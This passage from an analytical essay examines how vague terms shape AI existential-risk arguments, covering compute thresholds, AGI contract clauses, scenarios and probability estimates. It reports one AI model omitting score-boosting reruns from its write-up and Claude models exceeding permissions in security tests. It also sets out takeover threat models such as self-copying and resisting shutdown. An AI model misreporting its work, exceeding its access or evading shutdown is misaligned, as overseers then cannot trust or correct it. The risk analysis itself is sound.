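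Researchers therefore still have to use judgement when they choose the tasks, decide whose working speed counts as human and pick a success rate. Anyone who uses the resulting number in an argument about risk has to use judgement too, because no known number of hours marks the point where people lose control. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. METR can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need a manager's regular feedback.

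### Computing power in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these as models that display generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition about as vague as most definitions of general intelligence. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical threshold for training compute. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the test is whether a model was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can produce language or turn text into images or video.

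A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just above the threshold.

The law is meant to regulate what models can do, but computing power is only a rough guide to that. The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>, and the final text raised it tenfold without any change in the models. As developers find more efficient methods, they can also get the same abilities while staying below the threshold. The Commission deals with such cases by making the number only indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the threshold doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or enlarge images,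 and that a model below it may count if it shows substantial generality. Regulators therefore still have to judge generality in difficult cases, although the number was supposed to replace that concept.

The Act presumes that models above a separate threshold have "high-impact capabilities". Another law firm, Slaughter and May, gives this threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but it would be a mistake to infer that a model above it could overpower anybody or that a model below it is safe.

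### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A contract needs a definition that two companies with opposite interests can both apply. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to say when that would be. In its charter, OpenAI described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but didn't explain how to count the work or what "most" means.

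In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are measurable, but they depend on prices, advertising and competition as well as on what a system can do. A popular chatbot might meet the definition while a far more capable research system with few customers failed to. The companies could also disagree about whether a system that hadn't yet earned the money was "able" to.

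In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This protected Microsoft from a declaration that suited only OpenAI, but the panel would still have had to decide what AGI meant. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The companies solved their problem by using dates, which are easy to check but give no information about AI.

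### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. Either a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic "observes or expects" two years of normal progress in one year. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

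This is much more specific than "intelligence explosion" because it specifies a company, a rate and a cause. Yet people with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR later put the speed-up at about twofold, and on 6 November Cotra concluded from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

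On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a document in which it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

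It makes sense to count expectations because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't check a decision based on expectations. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Without a date, the filing's forecast can't be proved wrong. Anthropic could still act early and remove much of this problem by publishing a predicted rate and the month in which it will compare the prediction with the results.

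A threshold also has little effect unless crossing it changes what someone does. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats from its own staff and systems. According to the filing, the company is still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

### Two scenarios

A scenario describes a chain of events instead of setting a single number. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe in two parts, as an alternative to the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, which is slow, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A city that wants less crime, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the AI might do so by discouraging victims from going to the police. As companies and governments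 rely on more systems like this, people gradually lose their influence over society's direction. In the second part, training, like competition in an economy, produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

Christiano's story doesn't depend on a single superintelligent system, or even on a moment when anyone loses control. It also has no dates or quantities, which makes it hard to refute, but researchers could add them. For example, in cities that hand policing decisions to AI, they could compare reported crime with anonymous surveys of victims. If both measures kept falling together for ten years, the policing example would look much weaker.

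*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is far more detailed. It describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 and includes numerical predictions so that people can test them. In one of its endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Early in 2026, the project tested its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, an event due after two years would take just over three. The project later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

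Scoring even a story this specific takes judgement. In November Mowshowitz described the doubling of progress at Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The earlier grading came months before and combined many predictions, while Mowshowitz was looking at one, so the two assessments don't contradict each other. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the project's models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, the company wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

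Every detail added to a story gives readers another thing to check and lowers the probability that the whole story is true. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the steps before, have a joint chance of only about 11%. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has said that they expected events to take longer than the scenario's dates even when they published it. Readers can easily miss how unlikely a detailed scenario is, because a vivid account is easier to imagine than a vague one and so may seem more likely.

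The opposite mistake is to conclude that catastrophe is unlikely because one particular story about it is unlikely. If there were twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, the total chance would be 40%. Refuting one story would lower that total by at most two percentage points, since some of its probability might move to the others. Correct early predictions also don't establish that a scenario's ending is right. *AI 2027* could have been right about every model released in 2025 and still be wrong about whether AI would want the land for solar panels.

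### Rewriting one sentence

The same method can turn a slogan into claims that people can investigate. For example, one could restate "a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would gain control" as follows.

| | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Within five years, an AI system will complete month-long projects in hacking, finance and persuasion at least half the time, without human help. | Systems keep failing at real projects of this length, even as their scores on software tests rise. |
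| Access | At least one large company will let such a system use the internet, spend money and start copies of itself without a person approving each step. | Inspectors find that every company with such a system requires approval, and that the system can't get round the requirement. |
| Behaviour | While doing ordinary work, the system will sometimes disobey explicit instructions in order to get more money, computers or access. | It almost never does so in thousands of trials in which it has the chance and strong reason to think the situation is real. |
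| Resistance | When staff cancel its passwords and shut down its computers, some copies will keep running for at least a month. | In repeated drills on a closed network, staff stop every copy within a day, although the system has orders to resist. |
| Scale | The remaining copies will disrupt electricity, communications and weapons so badly that people can't regain control. | Operators show in exercises that they can isolate these services and run them without AI. |

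The rewritten version doesn't mention superintelligence. It replaces "wrong goal" with a claim about what the system does under instructions, and "control" with three claims about what a company permits, what its staff can stop and what society can repair. Existing evidence now bears on particular rows. Hong's results are evidence against the claim that today's models already have the ability in the first row, but they don't show what models will do in five years. The cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic give the behaviour claim only limited support, because a clear enough instruction usually stopped the models.

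The figures in the table are stipulations, and whoever makes the argument should be able to defend them. If a system could do irreversible damage in an afternoon, a month of survival is the wrong test, and drills in which staff always stop the system within a day would not show that it is safe. It is best to settle the figures before looking at the results. Otherwise, a proponent can keep postponing the date and a critic can keep asking for longer projects.

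The claim about behaviour is the hardest to test because a system with a concealed goal might obey only until it had a real chance to succeed. Nobody can safely run a full test of the claim about scale either, so evidence will have to come from partial exercises and from engineers who know how the services fail.

The table also covers only one way people could lose control. In the first part of Christiano's story, the systems may obey their instructions and people may never try to shut them down, because the systems are making money and the reported figures look good. People could lose control this way even if the behaviour and resistance claims were both false, so this story needs its own table.

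Reassuring slogans should also be replaced with specific claims. For "We can always switch it off", these would cover who has the authority to do it, how they would find every copy, how long it would take and whether they would accept the loss of everything that depends on the system. A single drill in which a company's staff could not list all the computers running its AI would be strong evidence against the slogan.

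## Deciding how much weight an argument with vague concepts deserves

Replacing every abstract word with a specific claim takes time, and some premises will still depend on vague concepts when a government or company has to decide what to do. People who know the arguments well disagree about how much to trust such premises. Even among those who distrust the concepts, estimates of the risk range from about one in a thousand to about one in ten.

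### The case for giving them little weight

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel compared the classic argument to a mathematical proof with missing steps. A proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem, however good the other steps are. In 1821, for example, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel described an exception five years later. The proof had looked sound because "converges" had two senses that nobody had yet separated. Mathematicians eventually distinguished them and found that the theorem holds only in the stronger sense.

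An argument with a gap can still have a true conclusion, but the reader has to rely on other evidence for it. In 2020 Garfinkel put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. A questioner suggested, as a rule of thumb, about 10% for someone convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for someone who rejects them but still expects AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found these numbers reasonable, though he thought the classic arguments might support a much higher figure if they worked. He also thought his own range was more than high enough to justify a lot of work. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, even a 0.1% chance would mean about eight million expected deaths.

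The forecaster Nuño Sempere explained in January 2023 why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. One reason was that he distrusted long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. His example was a tax on the value of land. In theory, such a tax distorts nobody's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed and an owner can't change the value of the bare site. This reasoning seems sound and has persuaded many people, but the word "value" makes it easy to overlook that in practice somebody has to measure what the bare site is worth, and the tax may cause inefficiency at that step.

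Sempere thinks that many of the early concerns came from imagining either an idealised mathematical agent or a far more powerful version of Eurisko, an early AI program. He considers this a good way to think of what could go wrong, but not a way to show that it will. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable machine would be very dangerous, and that AI may eventually become capable enough. But he doubts that this reasoning identifies the dangers of the next few systems, because a danger that would be overwhelming in an arbitrarily capable machine may first appear in a milder form.

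He also warns that readers may meet many unanswered arguments for alarm even if good answers exist. A small, intelligent group has spent years developing the case for alarm, while people who find it absurd usually go and do something else. This is a reason to be cautious about judging the case by the number of unanswered arguments, though it doesn't identify an error in any of them.

Alex Turner, who proved some of the theorems about power, is more concerned about names. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, he quotes an old complaint about programmers who called the main loop of a program "understand" before showing that it understood anything. The suggested alternative is a name like "G0034", which would force the programmer to convince people that the loop implements some part of understanding. Turner's list of risky terms includes "agents", "optimization pressure" and even "power-seeking".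 He concedes that some of these terms are useful and that people need them to communicate.

The same substitution works on arguments. If we replace "reward" with "the number that determines how training changes the system", the conclusion that a system trained with rewards will want rewards needs a separate argument, even if it seemed natural before. When Turner's essay first appeared, as *Dreams of AI alignment*, one reader thought that Cotra had relied heavily on the word "reward" to predict a trained system's long-term goals. Another replied that she had been reasonably careful, and pointed to a passage where she acknowledges that "maximize reward" is ambiguous. A suggestive name is a reason to check an argument, but the argument is sometimes sound.

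### The case for taking them seriously

A vague concept can still have clear cases. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof paper that Garfinkel co-wrote in 2017, argues that no machine could be larger than a person, partly because nobody can define largeness. Height, weight and volume may rank two objects differently, but a cargo ship is larger than a person by all three. Carlsmith makes a similar point about intelligence with an analogy to houses. Many different qualities make a house good to live in, but a mansion can still be better than a shack. He also uses "more intelligent" to mean better at abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, not better at "achieving objectives", so he doesn't assume that intelligence brings power.

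Some vague concepts mark a difference that matters in practice. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and can spread, but isn't trying to spread. "Trying" has no exact definition here, but people containing a leak don't have to worry that it will study their barriers and wait for the guards to change shifts.

A vague concept can also guide research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal-directedness only "intuitively", as an agent's drive to pursue goals, and treats it as a matter of degree. The paper still uses the concept to propose a safer kind of AI. It argues that most kinds of loss of control require a system to have intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world, so removing any one of them should help. That argument is enough to suggest what to build, but anyone certifying that a finished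 system had no goals would need one of the measures of goal-directedness, with all its limitations.

Rohin Shah takes the lack of definitions as a sign of how hard the problem of AI risk is. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, he summarises Paul Christiano's view that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out within ten years to be either solvable or provably impossible. Shah agrees, but says AI risk isn't a clean problem, because every formal statement of it relies on intuitive concepts such as "optimization" and "trying to do something". He infers that it may take longer to solve. If he is right, vagueness isn't purely a reason for calm, because missing definitions make it harder to specify a safe system even as they weaken the evidence for danger.

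Waiting for definitions could take a very long time. Mathematicians used series productively for generations before they separated the senses of "converges". According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early AI researchers also had no standard definition of intelligence, and made progress by studying particular abilities such as reasoning and language use. The paper also notes that without one, researchers test different things and find it hard to build on one another's results.

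People may never agree on a definition of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept". Such a concept mixes description with praise or blame, so competent people go on disagreeing about it whatever the evidence. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. A government that put off preparing for AI until such a dispute ended might wait forever.

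Some writers conclude that people should act before the uncertainty is resolved. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accepts that self-improvement might bring diminishing returns and stop, but argues that nobody can prudently rule out an intelligence explosion. This standard is easy to meet, because there are many things we can't rule out. It justifies light precautions more easily than burdensome ones. Requiring companies to list every computer running their most capable models would be useful in many scenarios, so the case for it doesn't depend much on any single concept. A worldwide ban on training such models would need a stronger case.

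In the conversation that Shah summarises, Hanson argued for waiting because effort achieves much more once the problem is clear or researchers have a concrete design to work on, and he thought neither was true at the time. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the problem, and feared that thousands of enthusiastic fans predicting doom would teach the public to ignore later warnings. Developers now have concrete designs to test, so his standard supports considerably more work than it did then. It still counts against confident predictions about systems that nobody knows how to build.

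### How wording changes an estimate

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his 2021 figures beside two invented sets that differ only in how strictly a reader interprets premises 3 and 4.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
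| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 4. Some seek power with a high impact | 65% | 30% | 85% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 1% | about 12% |

"Much harder" might mean, read strictly, that careful, well-funded developers still fail after years of effort, or, read loosely, only that safe systems cost noticeably more. Carlsmith made premise 4 more specific by suggesting a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People could still disagree about how much of the damage from a cyberattack to blame on a system's pursuit of power. Two readers who expect the same events could therefore reach overall estimates that differ tenfold.

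But part of this difference comes from mistakenly leaving premise 5 at 40% when premise 4 is read loosely. The loose reading includes milder situations, in which humanity is less likely to lose its power, so the probability of premise 5 should fall. If it falls to 17%, the loose total returns to 5%. The strict total is too low because it leaves out catastrophes that don't meet the strict conditions. Even if premise 5 were certain, the strict total could not exceed about 3%. Carlsmith acknowledges that disasters could occur even if some of his premises are false, and would add a percentage point or two to his total for them. He also notes that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment seems less ambiguous than the separate steps. Anyone using his method should also estimate that probability directly, and investigate if the two answers differ.

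He tried some checks of this kind. A version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. His low and high guesses for the six premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so the second decimal place in any such product is meaningless. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

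The step-by-step format may also push estimates down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith's question makes disaster seem to require a series of failures, while the alternative makes safety seem to require a series of successes. Sempere thinks the low totals may reflect both a biased method and a real need for several things to happen before disaster, and would give some probability to each explanation.

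The last premise depends on wording too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that writers often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes that existential risk should mainly mean the risk of human extinction. Carlsmith's report uses a broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without extinction. Under the narrower definition, if only half of the cases of permanent disempowerment ended in extinction, the probability of premise 6 would fall to 50% and the total to under 3%, even though the expected future would be the same. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that narrow categories can falsely reassure people in this way, because the excluded risks still exist.

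Published estimates therefore need their definitions beside them:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 0.1% to 1% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power |
| Sempere | About 10% | "Doom", which he does not define |
| Shah | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI if people concerned with the long term do nothing extra to prevent it |
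| Christiano, in Shah's summary | About 10% | The share of the future's expected value lost because of AI |

Christiano's figure could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of a tenth of it, so the last three rows agree less than they appear to.

Sempere suggests averaging the risk an argument implies with the risk the reader would otherwise assign, weighted by the chance that the argument's concepts can support its reasoning. If an argument implies an 80% risk, its concepts have an even chance of being good enough, and the reader would otherwise put the risk at 5%, the combined estimate is ½ × 80% + ½ × 5% = 42.5%. If the argument instead implied a 0.1% risk, the estimate would rise to about 2.5%. Doubting an argument's concepts therefore moves the estimate towards what the reader would believe without the argument, which may be higher or lower.

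### Predictions about early failures

Readers can also judge the concepts by looking at old predictions, since a useful concept should help people anticipate events. In 2020 Garfinkel predicted that if training methods tended to make systems deceptive, people would see failed or harmless acts of deception before any catastrophic ones.

Since then, AI systems have misled people about their work and exceeded their permissions without causing a catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention in its write-up the reruns that improved its score, and Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Garfinkel expected roughly this order of events. People noticed the failures, investigated them and in some cases found changes to training that helped.

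People who are more worried can also claim these events as support. Their theories predicted that capable systems would sometimes deceive people or take what they were not given, and leading developers have not prevented it. Carlsmith, too, expected early "warning shots", which he compared to the lies children tell, but he gave three reasons why they might not be enough:

- Developers may correct the behaviour without correcting its cause. A system that they penalise for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.
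- More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so visible failures may become rarer even if the underlying problem remains.
- Some developers may continue anyway, because they think the risk is small or want to keep up with competitors.

Small failures were likely under both views, so observing them does little to decide between the two. If such failures had been 90% likely by now under each view, observing them would not change the relative odds of the two views at all. The failures are evidence against the view that AI would show no such tendencies, and against the view that the first serious sign of trouble would be the catastrophe itself.

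The two views differ more about what happens next. Shah was optimistic because he expected researchers to solve the problems they saw instead of applying superficial fixes, and he thought pessimists would probably disagree with him about this. It would help to know whether a fix made for one model still works on much stronger models, including in tests that those models can't recognise as tests. Carlsmith points out that warnings are less useful if highly capable systems follow soon after them, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes such a short gap more likely.

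Carlsmith's second reason could make the pessimistic view impossible to refute, if frequent failures count as evidence of danger and rare failures count as evidence of hidden danger. Pessimists can avoid this by naming in advance a result that would reassure them, and optimists should name one that would alarm them. Christiano did so. According to Shah, Christiano expected to change his mind mainly on evidence from more powerful systems, such as a system that behaved well until it had a chance to turn on people, then turned on them without causing a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 don't fit that description, because the models were pursuing their assigned task.

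Readers can also check whether people's reasons have changed while their conclusion has stayed the same. Garfinkel called this "justification drift" in 2018 and compared it to a warning light on a car's dashboard. The emphasis has since moved from one rapidly self-improving machine to many systems that seek power. Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the basic concern has stayed the same, namely that advanced agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower people if their objectives were bad. People should revise their arguments as they learn, so new reasons are not suspicious in themselves. But someone who has abandoned a premise that provided much of their confidence should be less confident until new evidence replaces it.

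### Vagueness in reassuring arguments

A system's ability to say what people want doesn't show that it would act accordingly. This applies to Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer, and to the common reassuring argument that a truly intelligent system would understand what we meant and so would not turn the world into paperclips.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. A program built to lose would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and it would not begin trying to win even if it learned exactly what people mean by words like "good" and "right". If "truly intelligent" includes caring about what people meant, the argument becomes true by definition, but then nobody has shown that developers will build systems that are truly intelligent in that sense.

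The argument still has some force against the original paperclip story. Garfinkel observed in 2018 that machine learning can produce behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, and he saw no clear reason why human preferences should be an exception. Later language models largely support his view. Developers can now give a system a usable idea of what people care about without writing it all down. That makes accidents in which a machine takes a crude instruction literally, because it has no better information, less likely. It does much less to rule out a system that knows what people want but has learned in training to pursue something else.

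"AI is only a tool" is another reassurance that depends on an ambiguous word. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes tools, which carry out particular instructions, from agents, which keep steering towards an outcome. But the same model can be either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how ordinary software can make a language model act like an agent by including a goal in the text the model reads before each step. Anyone who claims that a model is a tool therefore has to specify the software around it, and the claim may stop being true when a customer connects the model to something else.

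Critics of the focus on existential risk can also be vague about harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who in her book moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. These harms may well deserve more attention than they get. To show that they deserve more than extinction risk does, a critic would have to say how many people each harm affects, how badly, and how likely it is.

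Optimistic claims about general AI use the same undefined term as the warnings. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that most papers on the subject don't define "general purpose", and that this lets people present the technology as both a solution to the world's problems and a threat to its existence. OpenAI, for instance, has written that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help people make scientific discoveries. An investor who dismisses warnings about AGI because nobody can define it should discount these claims for the same reason.
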